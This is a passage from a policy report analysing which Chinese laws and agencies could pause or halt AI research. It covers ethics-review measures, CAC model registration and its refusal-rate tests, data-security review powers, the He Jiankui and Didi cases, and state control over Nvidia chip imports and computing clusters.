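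### When the lab's committee does not act

Article 17 gives the power to suspend a project to the lab's ethics committee or the service centre. The measures put ministries and provinces in charge of supervising reviews, but give them no express power to suspend a project in the committee's place. If a committee approved a project that MIIT considered dangerous and refused to reconsider, MIIT would have no express power under the measures to suspend it. Officials have more influence over a service centre, because they supervise it directly.

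The 2023 measures also make each institution responsible for investigating its own violations first. If the institution or its leaders are under suspicion, the body above it takes over. Where no such body exists, as with many private companies, the provincial science and technology department organises the investigation. Violations include running a project without the required review, going beyond what the reviewers approved, and using false documents to win approval.

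Officials' powers to respond to harmful or unethical research depend largely on how it was funded. Under Article 112 of the Science and Technology Progress Law, if research endangers national security, public interests or human health, or violates scientific ethics, the competent department must order the lab to correct the violation. If the lab has received public research money or made illegal gains, the department must also terminate or cancel the research, recover the public funds and confiscate the gains. In serious cases, it can temporarily bar the lab from publicly funded research and from applying for permits for related scientific work.

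Article 113 covers breaches of research management rules, which could include skipping an ethics review. It also lets authorities order a correction by a deadline, but they can terminate only publicly funded projects. A state-backed institute such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory is therefore much more exposed to termination than a private company that pays for its own experiments. DeepSeek is a harder case because it is unclear whether a state-backed fund's investment in a company counts as public research funding.

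An order to correct a violation can still halt private research. If the violation is a missing review, the obvious correction is to pause the project until the review is complete. But if the lab has the required approvals, officials would have to show that the research itself breaks Article 107 or another law. They would also have to decide whether "correction" means closing the project or only making it safer, which the law does not settle.

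Article 32 of the 2026 measures also cites the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. These laws allow heavier penalties when a project violates them, for example by misusing personal data, but they provide little basis for penalizing a lab whose only fault is a poor ethics review. Prosecutors would likewise need a crime defined in another law.

Article 109 of the Science and Technology Progress Law also protects researchers against excessive intervention by providing for sanctions against people responsible for abusing power to restrict or suppress research in violation of the law. A company could challenge an agency's order under the general law on administrative decisions, but it would find it harder to use that law against a suspension by its own ethics committee, because the committee is not a government agency.

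### A lab that automates its own research

A private lab in Hangzhou might plan to automate AI research with a group of AI agents. The agents would propose changes to a training method, write the code, run training experiments, judge the results and choose what to try next. Only employees would use the system, and the lab would pay for it from its own funds.

The work is technological development carried out in China, so it easily meets the first condition of Article 2. Using foreign data centres would complicate this, but the lab could hardly argue that research planned and supervised in Hangzhou took place wholly abroad. The ethical risk condition is harder to meet. The project uses no human subjects and makes no decisions about the public, so the lab could reasonably conclude that it is ordinary software engineering and never apply for review.

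A lab's ethics committee could reasonably conclude that research on agents with access to large amounts of computing power needs review, because the agents might attack outside systems or produce a model that does, which would be a risk to public order. Article 2 requires only that an activity "may" pose such a risk, so the text supports review, but it does not clearly compel a reluctant lab to reach the same conclusion.

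The list entry on integrating humans and machines does not fit the agents, which work on code and chips. The entry on public opinion also fits them poorly, but it could cover the models they train, since almost any capable language model can write persuasive political messages. If officials read the entry that broadly, most development of large language models would need re-examination unless Article 26 exempted it.

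The entry on autonomous decisions is the closest match. The agents would be highly autonomous, but the entry covers systems for situations with safety or health risks, which suggests a self-driving car or a medical system more than a research cluster. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so officials could argue that the entry covers the project because of the risk of a cyberattack. MIIT, which has the power to interpret the measures together with other departments, could adopt that reading without changing the list.

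The lab would probably treat the project as unlisted. If it applied for ethics review at all, its own committee would decide within 30 days and might not review the project again for a year.

MIIT and MOST could close much of this gap by adding one entry for systems that design, run and evaluate the training of other AI models with little human involvement. Zhejiang would then have to organise an expert panel before the project could start. The lab would have to register the approved project, report on it every year and have its committee check it about every six months. Starting the project without re-examination would be a violation specifically listed in the 2023 measures, so officials would no longer have to prove that the lab had misjudged the ethical risk.

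If the ministries added an entry to the list, they would also have to specify how much human involvement exempts a project. Otherwise, labs could avoid the requirement by having an engineer approve each experiment without really checking it. The ministries would also need a rule for projects already running, because the measures do not specify whether a new entry applies to them at once. The penalties would stay the same, so a privately funded lab that ignored the requirement would first face an order to correct the fault.

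### The He Jiankui case

China's best-known order to stop a scientist concerned gene editing, not AI. On 25 November 2018 *MIT Technology Review* reported that He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, was trying to create gene-edited babies. He then announced that twin girls had already been born. On 29 November a vice minister of science and technology said on state television that the ministry had ordered a halt to the scientific activities of those involved.

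The order came four days after the experiment became public, too late to stop it. On 21 January 2019, investigators in Guangdong province announced preliminary findings that He Jiankui had forged ethics approval documents and deliberately avoided supervision. The university dismissed him the same day. On 30 December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Two collaborators received shorter sentences.

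The court relied on an offence meant for people who treat patients without a licence, because China had no specific crime of implanting gene-edited embryos. The legislature created one in December 2020 by amending the Criminal Law. The amendment took effect on 1 March 2021, and the crime carries a maximum sentence of seven years. The Civil Code, passed in May 2020, requires research on human genes and embryos to comply with the law and not endanger health, violate ethics or harm public interests. The re-examination list in the 2023 ethics measures includes research on altering the genes of human embryos.

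The He Jiankui case shows that Beijing can stop a named scientist within days once his work becomes a public scandal. It is weaker evidence that ethics review can find hidden research, because He Jiankui evaded review with forged papers and journalists exposed him. The case also involved one scientist at a public university that could dismiss him, whereas a private AI company running an approved project would have no employer above it. Prosecutors would also have no equivalent of the medical licence to rely on, because China does not license people to train AI models.

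### Enforcement since April 2026

No agency is publicly known to have halted an AI project or punished a lab under the 2026 measures in the eight months since they took effect. Some decisions may have gone unpublished, especially those of company committees. AI enforcement in 2026 has focused on other matters, mainly the labelling of AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). A four-month campaign by regulators in Shanghai, Zhejiang and other provinces, described in Li's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, targeted unsafe training data, misinformation, illegal content and harm to children, but not missing ethics reviews.

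Officials have concentrated on building the review system. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that MIIT ran a pilot from 1 June to 30 November, starting in provinces with national pilot zones for AI. The pilot required companies and research institutes to carry out reviews across key industries, according to MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026). Provinces nominated one or two cities each, and MIIT checked progress monthly.

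The pilot set modest targets. Provincial authorities had to conduct at least three expert reviews of high-risk projects, according to *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Other tasks included developing more than five standards and building a database of risk cases. Successful regions could expect publicity and preferential funding, so they had a reason to set up reviews but not necessarily to reject projects. MIIT's vice minister, Xin Guobin, told journalists in August that several cities were carrying out this work (闫, 2026, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*).

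The pilot's results could matter more than the number of reviews, because MIIT planned to use them to update the list of high-risk activities. The pilot ended days ago, and the ministries have not announced a new entry for automated AI research.

MOST has also published guidance for particular fields. Its August guidelines on AI in medical imaging cover work from basic algorithm research to clinical use, according to *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步* (刘, 2026). Under the guidelines, researchers should test algorithms across different hospitals, devices and patient groups. The guidelines also set out what ethics committees should look for.

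The guidelines on intelligent robots that MOST issued on 30 November are more relevant to automated research. They say humans should be able to pause, adjust or terminate a robot's actions, according to China's state broadcaster CCTV. Developers of robots that keep learning and adapting should monitor whether the learning weakens human supervision, define which decisions the robot may make alone and set points at which a person must confirm its actions. A similar rule for research agents could require an engineer to approve each large training run. However, the guidelines do not cover software agents, so a lab's ethics committee would have to choose to apply the same standard to them.

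## Algorithm filing and model registration

Before a company offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China, it must show the CAC how it built and tested the system. Officials decide whether the company can proceed, whereas in ethics review a lab's own committee usually decides. However, officials make this decision only after the lab has trained the model. The requirement comes from three sets of rules that took effect in 2022 and 2023.

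### Recommendation algorithms (2022)

The first rules took effect on 1 March 2022. They cover algorithms that select or rank what users see, such as a video app's feed, and "generative or synthetic" ones. Only services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilisation" have to file, which roughly means services that can shape what many people think or move them to act together. The two later sets of rules use the same test.

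Providers must file within ten working days after the service starts, according to Toner, Creemers and Webster's (2022) translation of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*. They submit their name, the algorithm's type and field of use, and a self-assessment report. According to Sheehan, the registry also collects information on which datasets the developer used for training. The national or provincial CAC office then has 30 working days to issue a filing number or explain which documents are missing. The only ground for refusal in the rules is incomplete paperwork.

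Officials have more power once the service is running. They can assess the algorithm and set a deadline for fixing any problems. For many violations they start with a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the fault. If the provider refuses to correct it or the case is serious, they can suspend "information updates", which keeps new content off the service, and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. They can also cancel a filing obtained with false documents. The provider could keep developing its next algorithm while any of these measures applied.

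### Deep synthesis (2023)

"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for AI that generates or alters text, sound, images or video, including deepfakes. Rules on deep synthesis took effect on 10 January 2023 and extended the filing duty to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology for someone else's services. A lab with no app of its own may therefore have to file if it supplies a voice-cloning model to a video platform. Companies that provide tools for generating faces or voices must also assess the tools' security or hire a professional body to do it.

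The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), translated in the AGORA database of AI laws, also require app stores to check a service's security assessment and filing (Article 13). A store must act against a service that breaks the rules, for example by refusing to list it or removing it. A store can therefore block a product without any formal order to its developer.

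Article 21 lets officials act before anyone has broken a rule. If they find a relatively large information security risk, they can immediately require the provider or its technical supporter to suspend updates, new user accounts or other related services. They could, for example, make a lab cut off an app's access to a model that was producing convincing fake emergency broadcasts. The article does not let them stop the lab from training a successor that it has not yet put into service.

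### Generative AI services (2023)

Regulators finished the deep synthesis rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the CAC soon judged them insufficient. The generative AI measures followed on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services that meet the public opinion test. Article 22 counts a company as a provider even if it only sells access to a model through a programming interface (API) that other companies' software can use.

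The CAC's April 2023 draft had been stricter. It required training data and output to be "true and accurate", which Sheehan thought a chatbot might never achieve. Under the final text, providers are to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

Article 21 of the measures lets officials suspend a service after a violation, but two other articles affect a lab's work more directly. Article 19 lets inspectors make a provider explain the source of its training data, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm operates. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal output to stop it and correct the fault through steps such as further training. This requirement directs part of the lab's technical work, but only to repair a model already in public use. Article 20 lets the CAC have other bodies take technical measures, such as blocking access, against services based abroad.

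### How registration became a licence

Article 17 mentions only a security assessment and an algorithm filing. In practice the CAC also requires companies to complete a separate model registration (*da moxing bei'an*, "large-model filing") before launch.

| | Algorithm filing | Model registration |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The algorithm behind a service | The generative AI service, including its training data and output |
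| Timing | Within 10 working days after launch | Before launch |
| Deadline for officials | 30 working days | None in the 2023 measures |
| Grounds for refusal | Incomplete documents | None listed in the 2023 measures |

China's Administrative Licensing Law bars ministries from creating licences through their own rules, which may be why the CAC calls model registration a filing. It still works like a licence, because a company cannot lawfully launch without completing it. Registration also has no deadline or listed grounds, which gives officials more discretion than they have over algorithm filing.

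According to Sun's *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (2026), an application includes a self-assessment report of more than 100 pages covering the origin of the training data, content tests and emergency plans. Beijing's internet regulator gives applicants one-to-one guidance. In February 2026 it said that the average filing time there had fallen to two months and that 216 models had completed the process (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026).

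By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed national registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had completed a simpler local procedure for products that call a model someone else has already registered. The national total was 748 at the end of 2025, after 446 additions that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC therefore approved more services in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Its announcement does not give the number of submissions or refusals, so the approval rate is unknown.

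The CAC recorded only one change to an existing registration in September and October, although developers update their models often. Some may have registered new versions as new services. Where developers have not done so, officials know much less about a model's later versions than about the one they approved.

### The tests in GB/T 45654-2025

The main technical standard for registration is GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025, according to CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). It sets requirements for training data, the model and the provider's safety measures. An appendix lists the main risks in training data and generated content. Sun counts 31 of them, in five categories. The standard grew out of a 2024 technical document that lists risks including algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, according to CSET's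 *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*.

A summary by Tech Jacks Solutions gives the pass marks for two of the tests. For the first, the developer needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. Testers ask 300 of them, and the model must refuse at least 95%. The second test uses 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 legitimate ones, and the model may refuse no more than 5%, so a developer can't pass with a model that refuses almost everything. Developers must also keep a list of banned keywords and update it weekly.

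These two tests measure how a model answers questions. A model could pass both and still be able to break into computer networks or run AI experiments on its own. Registration therefore shows that a model handles sensitive questions acceptably, but it is weak evidence about the dangers that might lead a government to halt research.

Because of the data requirements, a review just before launch can influence a training run that began months earlier. Tracing the sources of billions of documents after training is hard, so a lab that plans a public launch has to keep records from the start. It may also leave out data that it could not defend in an application.

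### The research exemption

Article 2 of the 2023 measures exempts AI that a lab has not offered to the mainland public, regardless of computing power or capability, so even the most capable model in China could qualify. It is less clear whether a lab that runs a public chatbot, as most leading labs do, can use the exemption for its other models. The better reading is that it can, because the first sentence of Article 2 applies the measures to the use of generative AI to provide public services, and the penalty clause allows officials to suspend only those services. DeepSeek would then have to comply for its chatbot but not for a separate model that only its researchers use. Read literally, however, the exemption is for organisations that "have not provided" public services, so DeepSeek might lose it for everything it does.

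Article 7 regulates how providers handle data in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. If a lab adapts one base model for both a chatbot and an internal research agent, the data rules cover that model's pre-training. They would not cover a base model intended only for research.

The measures regulate services and do not mention publishing a model's weights for others to download. A company that used the downloaded model to provide a service to the Chinese public would need approval, but it is unclear whether the lab that published the weights would. A lab that sold access only to customers abroad would fall outside the measures, although export rules might apply.

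### Changes in 2026

Article 20, the AI article added to the Cybersecurity Law, took effect on 1 January 2026. Sun writes that the amended law provides for fines, suspension or removal from app stores when a model is not submitted for registration or fails it. But Article 20 places no detailed duties on companies, as Legal 500 points out, so officials would need other provisions to punish them. Its main effect on research may come later, because the CAC could cite its call for stronger "security supervision" as grounds for a rule on models still inside a lab.

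China's legislature has not yet published a draft of its planned general AI law, but the law could also require approval earlier in a model's development. A proposal led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences includes licences for high-risk AI activities and special duties for developers of foundation models, the large general models on which other products run. If lawmakers counted large training runs as high-risk activities, labs would need permission before starting one.

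The CAC has concentrated on enforcing the existing rules. In April 2026 it began a national campaign against AI products with missing filings, weak security checks, poorly managed training data or unlabelled AI content. Officials dealt with more than 14,000 products in the first phase, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). This total is over six times the number of services and applications that had completed filing or registration by the end of October. Officials did not necessarily remove all of these products. Local registrations rose from 133 in July and August (Yicai, *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026) to 224 in September and October, and the campaign may have pushed some developers to apply.

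New rules for human-like chat services took effect on 15 July. The CAC and four other departments issued them in April, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). The rules apply to services, such as AI companions, that imitate a person's character or way of communicating in order to sustain an emotional relationship. Ordinary customer service bots and work assistants are exempt.

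Providers with at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must complete a security assessment and file it with the provincial CAC before launch and after major changes. Conventus Law compares the practical effect to that of a licence. The rules also require providers to get separate consent before training a model on conversations that contain sensitive personal information.

Li reported that some major platforms responded by suspending their human-like role-play features pending further review. Li attributes the suspensions to the breadth of the new requirements and mentions no order to any of the companies. The CAC's next announcements suggest that such features are returning slowly, since only one of the 133 services that completed registration in September and October offered human-like interaction. New rules can therefore lead companies to withdraw a feature without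 individual orders, at least when it is a small part of their business.

AI agents also received their own rules in July. Zhao explains in *China's new AI rules* that earlier regulation gave little guidance on systems that plan tasks, use software tools and act with limited human involvement. Security researchers had shown that agents could leak company data or follow an attacker's hidden instructions. A research agent inside a lab could fail in the same ways, but the 2023 registration requirement would apply to it only if the lab offered it to the public.

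### Registration as a condition of survival

Charles Sun, writing in the American legal publication *Lawfare*, argues that registration gives the state much more control over AI companies than its name suggests. He calls it a "survival condition" because an unregistered model cannot legally operate in the Chinese market. Companies that compete for government contracts or computing subsidies have already accepted the state's standards. Chinese censors review films and books when they are finished, but model registration also involves examining the materials used to make the product.

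The argument is convincing for a company that depends on Chinese consumers for its income. Even Apple had to wait until July 2026 for permission to offer its AI features, which it will reportedly provide with Baidu and Alibaba (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). A smaller company without other income might not survive such a wait.

But Sun's main example shows that a company can operate outside China's registration system. Manus, an AI agent company founded in China, built its product on American models, sold subscriptions worldwide and moved its headquarters to Singapore. It did well enough that Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. Beijing blocked the sale through foreign investment review, a separate power it would not have needed if control over registration had been enough.

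An app developer doesn't need its own registration if it builds on a registered model and uses the local procedure, and a state-funded institute can work for years without a public product that would require one. The growth of the registry suggests that well-prepared applicants usually succeed. Registration is best understood as a condition for selling a model to the Chinese public, so it matters more to labs that need revenue soon.

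### Delay as pressure on research

The CAC could still use registration to influence research it has no power to regulate. If officials were worried about a lab's automated research project, they could delay registering its next chatbot until the lab paused the project. The Legislation Law forbids a ministry to expand its own powers by rule, so an open demand to pause the research would be hard to defend. But officials could instead ask for more tests or better records of the training data, and the lab would struggle to prove that they had another motive.

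A long delay would hurt a company such as Moonshot or DeepSeek, which wants to show investors growing sales before it lists its shares. It might drop the disputed project or move researchers onto safety tests for the application. It could also keep selling its older registered model or launch the new one abroad first. A lab with patient backers would be under much less pressure, and if it never intended to release the model, officials would have no application to delay.

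A delay also would not stop the lab from training new models or using the unreleased one to run experiments. The lab might even have more computing power for research than after a launch, because it would not yet need chips to answer the new chatbot's users.

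## Control over training data and chips

A developer waiting for its chatbot to be registered still has the data and chips it needs to train its next model. Chinese officials have separate powers over both. They could use published data laws to stop a training run because of a problem with the data, but not because of what the model can do. They control chips mostly through unpublished instructions, and have already used this control to change how labs train models.

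### The Data Security Law

The Data Security Law, which took effect on 1 September 2021, has no research exemption like the one in the generative AI measures. Article 3, in DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021), defines data as any record of information, and data handling as its collection, storage, use, processing and similar activities. Training a model on a collection of text is therefore data handling, even if the lab never releases the model.

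The law sorts data by the harm that would follow if someone altered, leaked or misused it. Ministries and local governments list "important data" in catalogues for their own sectors and regions. "Core data" concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, major public interests or important aspects of people's livelihoods, and stricter rules apply to it. Most text from public websites would fall into neither class. A lab that trained a model on a power grid's operating records would be much more likely to hold important data.

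Officials who find "relatively major risks" in a company's data handling can summon it to a meeting and tell it what to correct (Article 44). They do not have to show that it has broken any rule. The law sets no penalty for ignoring the summons itself, but a company that leaves a known risk uncorrected may breach Article 29, which requires immediate remedies.

Article 45 usually penalises breaches of the law's security duties in two steps. Officials first order a correction, give a warning and may fine the company up to 500,000 yuan. If the company refuses to make the correction or has caused serious consequences, such as a large leak, they can fine it up to 2 million yuan, suspend the relevant operations, revoke its licences or close the business for rectification, which would stop all of a lab's work, including training. For violations involving core data that endanger national security,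 officials can impose these heavier sanctions at once, with fines of up to 10 million yuan. Article 46 also allows suspension or loss of licence when a company illegally sends important data abroad.

Article 24 creates a security review for data handling that affects or may affect national security. The review's decisions are final, so a company cannot challenge them through an administrative appeal or in court. Like the review clause in the National Security Law, Article 24 sets out no procedure.

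### Grounds for stopping a training run

The Cybersecurity Review Measures supply much of the missing procedure. Thirteen agencies jointly issued the version in force since February 2022, and DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Review Measures (Revised)* (2022) contains its text. The review office is part of the CAC. The measures apply to online platforms whose data handling may affect national security, and to operators of critical infrastructure that buy network products such as servers and cloud services.

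Under Article 16, the participating agencies can initiate a review themselves, with approval from the Party commission whose office is the CAC. According to JD Supra, this presumably allows a review of any entity. A lab with a popular chatbot would probably count as an online platform, while a lab with no outside users could argue that it does not.

An ordinary review can take up to 60 working days after the office notifies the company. If the agencies disagree, a special procedure adds about 90 working days and can run longer. Time spent gathering extra documents does not count toward these limits. Article 16 obliges the company to reduce risks during the review as the reviewers require, so they could tell a lab on the first day to stop training on a disputed dataset.

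The State Council's 2024 regulation on network data contains a more explicit power to stop data handling. The regulation outranks the CAC's own rules, according to Ashurst's *China Releases New Regulations on Network Data Security Management*. If a company's handling of important data might endanger national security, Article 33 requires the competent provincial or central authority to order it to take measures such as correcting the problem or ceasing to handle that data, and the company must comply immediately (English text in Sabio, *Regulation on Network Data Security Management*).

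Officials would have to show that the lab was using important data and that this use might endanger national security, but they would not have to wait for a leak. The lab could still remove the data and restart training, since the order covers only the data. The regulation does not settle whether the lab could keep a model already partly trained on that data.

Article 28 extends some important-data duties to companies that handle the personal information of more than 10 million people, which would include the largest chatbot providers. It does not extend the stop power in Article 33 to them, so having many users does not by itself expose a lab to a stop order under that article.

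| Power | What officials must find | What they may order | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory summons (Data Security Law, Article 44) | A relatively major risk in data handling | Steps to remove the risk | A pause, if the lab complies |
| Security review (Data Security Law, Article 24; Review Measures, Article 16) | Data handling that affects or may affect national security | Interim measures, then a final decision | A possible pause from the first day |
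| Important-data order (2024 regulation, Article 33) | Use of important data that might endanger national security | Correction, or an end to handling that data | Stops a run that depends on the data |
| Heavier penalties (Data Security Law, Articles 45 and 46) | A breach of data duties, often with refusal or serious consequences | Suspension, closure for rectification or loss of licence | Can stop all of a company's training |

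The 2024 regulation also lets inspectors copy records and examine equipment. If they find relatively high security risks, they can make a company suspend "relevant services". A suspension would take a chatbot offline, but an internal training run is hard to describe as a service. Inspectors are not allowed to collect business information unrelated to data security, so they would have no clear right to examine a lab's new training method.

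An agency could therefore use data law to stop a training run. The security review is the easiest route, because it requires only that the data handling "may" affect national security, and the company cannot appeal. But if a lab trained a model on lawfully obtained public text and the model could break into computer networks, officials could not point to a problem with the data. They could argue that using any data to build a dangerous model affects national security. The wording might allow that argument, but the risks listed in the review measures concern infrastructure, supply chains and the theft, leakage or misuse of data.

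These laws can also affect some training abroad, because a lab has to get its data to the foreign data centre. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese engineers had carried suitcases of hard drives to Malaysia to train models there. The 2024 regulation requires a CAC security assessment before a company sends important data overseas, so the CAC could block such a transfer. The regulation exempts data that the authorities have not identified as important, and this exemption probably covers most text used to train language models. Separate draft export rules would also cover models trained on core data.

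### The Didi case

The best-known cybersecurity review concerned Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company. Didi listed on the New York Stock Exchange on 30 June 2021 and raised about $4.4 billion. Two days later the CAC announced a review and ordered the company to stop registering new users.

| Date | Event | Days after listing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2021 | Didi lists in New York | 0 |
| 2 July 2021 | The CAC opens its review and freezes sign-ups | 2 |
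| 4 July 2021 | The CAC orders app stores to remove Didi's main app | 4 |
| 21 July 2022 | The CAC fines Didi 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) | 386 |
| 16 January 2023 | Didi resumes registering new users | 565 |

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) imposed its restrictions on Didi within days but took more than a year to issue the penalty. Didi could not register new users for over 18 months, and its apps returned to the app stores only after that freeze ended. By then the company had left the New York exchange. Existing users could still book rides throughout, so the CAC stopped Didi's growth without shutting it down.

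The CAC's review of Didi began on a thin legal basis. The Data Security Law had not yet taken effect, and the 2020 version of the review measures dealt with purchases of network products and services. DigiChina noted at the time that it was unclear how Didi's listing related to those rules. The CAC later gave itself clearer authority by revising the measures. The new version added a clause on interim measures, covered platforms' data handling, and required a review before any company with the personal information of more than 1 million users lists abroad.

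Regulators can fine a company more than the Data Security Law's maximum of 10 million yuan. Didi paid more than 800 times that amount. In that case, the CAC also relied on the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 5% of a company's annual turnover. A lab that trained on illegally collected personal data could face a penalty on that scale.

The Didi case is good evidence that the CAC can restrict a large company within days and keep the restrictions in place with no clear end date. It is weaker evidence that the CAC can stop technical work, because Didi's engineers could keep improving its software during the freeze. To halt an AI training run, the CAC would have to use its power to demand interim measures in a way it did not with Didi.

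### Instructions on Nvidia chips

The state has directed labs' choice of chips much more openly than their choice of data. On 31 July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export rules. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. In August *Bloomberg* reported that officials had urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

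In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC had gone further and told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product made for China. Several had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips and had begun tests with server suppliers, but told the suppliers to stop after receiving the CAC's order. The CAC did not publish an order or cite a legal finding against the chip.

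China already had a formal procedure for excluding foreign hardware. In March 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a cybersecurity review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips. It announced 51 days later that Micron's products had failed the review, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. Private technology companies received the instructions on Nvidia chips without a published decision, which made the instructions faster to issue and easier to relax.

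State-funded data centres face a stricter rule. Reuters reported in November 2025 that government guidance required new projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove the foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Some projects stopped before construction began. It was unclear whether the guidance applied nationwide.

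Local governments have also used electricity prices to encourage the use of domestic chips. The *Financial Times* reported that month that provinces such as Gansu and Guizhou had increased subsidies that could cut the power bills of large data centres using domestic chips by up to half. Data centres with foreign chips did not qualify. Chinese chips needed more electricity for the same work, so the subsidies offset part of the cost of following official policy.

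These measures were reportedly meant to support China's chip industry and reduce security risks from American hardware. No report suggests that officials wanted to slow research on dangerous models. The measures show that officials can change which hardware a private lab trains on without having to defend the decision publicly. Officials could give similar instructions for safety reasons, but a lab would have more reason to resist an order to abandon a project than an order to change suppliers, which lets the project continue.

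### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek is the clearest case of direct pressure on a lab's research. After it released its R1 model in January 2025, the authorities encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend processors instead of Nvidia's, the *Financial Times* reported that August. DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascend chips but ran into persistent technical problems.

Training spreads one calculation over thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly. If a chip fails or the connections are slow, much of the cluster may have to wait. People in the industry told the *Financial Times* that Huawei's chips were less stable than Nvidia's, with weaker software and slower connections between chips. Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office to help, but they could not complete a successful training run.

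DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference, which needs less communication between chips. Problems with training on Huawei's chips were the main reason it missed a planned launch in May, according to one person with knowledge of the matter. Slow data labelling also contributed to the delay, which lasted months, although no official had ordered the lab to stop.

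The account comes from anonymous sources, and the word "encouraged" does not show how much choice DeepSeek had. Its return to Nvidia chips suggests that the pressure was not an outright ban, or that officials relented when the pressure threatened the country's best-known lab. To impose a real halt, officials would have had to stop DeepSeek from returning to Nvidia.

### Chip approvals in late 2026

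Beijing was already refusing foreign hardware when Washington allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, in December 2025. Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers told agents in January 2026 that the chips could not enter the country. A US commerce official said that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong by July (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

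Beijing then loosened its position. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) described plans to let companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy a limited number of the chips, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. Each company had to tell officials how many it needed and why. Soaring demand for AI processors helped persuade the authorities. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw the move as an attempt to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency.

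China's closest equivalent to advance approval of a training run is its requirement that companies justify new purchases of one imported chip. A company may have to describe the model it wants to train, and officials can approve fewer chips than it requested. But the requirement gives officials no say over training runs on chips that a lab already owns, and no published rule lists dangerous capabilities as a reason for refusal.

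By August, the first shipments had brought ByteDance and Tencent only about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, although the US had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland to support domestic chipmakers, and regulators said they could ship chips to Hong Kong. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes an approval system that still let in only limited numbers.

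Companies also turned to the RTX Pro 5500, a newer Nvidia card that US rules allow them to buy. In October, Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported that the three companies had ordered more than 3 million of the cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. The size of the orders suggests the companies expected Beijing to let the cards in. The immediate obstacle was supply, since Nvidia could meet only about 1% of Chinese demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*.

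In November Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced Nvidia chips in other countries. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) explains that renting such chips had let some companies get around earlier export limits. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that Tencent was considering moving up to half of its 2027 Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers and that Alibaba and ByteDance were making similar changes. The companies were responding to the US rule, not to an order from Beijing.

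The same report indicates how much losing chips can slow research. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot warned that losing overseas computing could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Domestic factories cannot produce enough chips to fill the gap. If Beijing also stopped imports, it could probably delay new frontier models by many months without ordering anyone to stop training. Doing so would also delay medical and commercial AI and slow a sector the government wants to grow.

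The US rule may also make a halt easier for Beijing to enforce. If Washington cuts off Chinese labs' access to overseas clusters, they will have to do more of their training in China, where officials control imports and can inspect data centres.

### Finding and cutting off computing clusters

Large clusters are hard to hide from the Chinese state. Local governments grant rights to use urban land, and state-owned companies run almost all of the electricity grid. New projects above a certain energy use also need an energy review before construction. The NDRC's 2023 rules required a separate review for projects using at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. The chips alone in a cluster of 10,000 H200s would draw about 7 megawatts. Running continuously, they would use about 61 million kilowatt-hours a year, more than twelve times that threshold.

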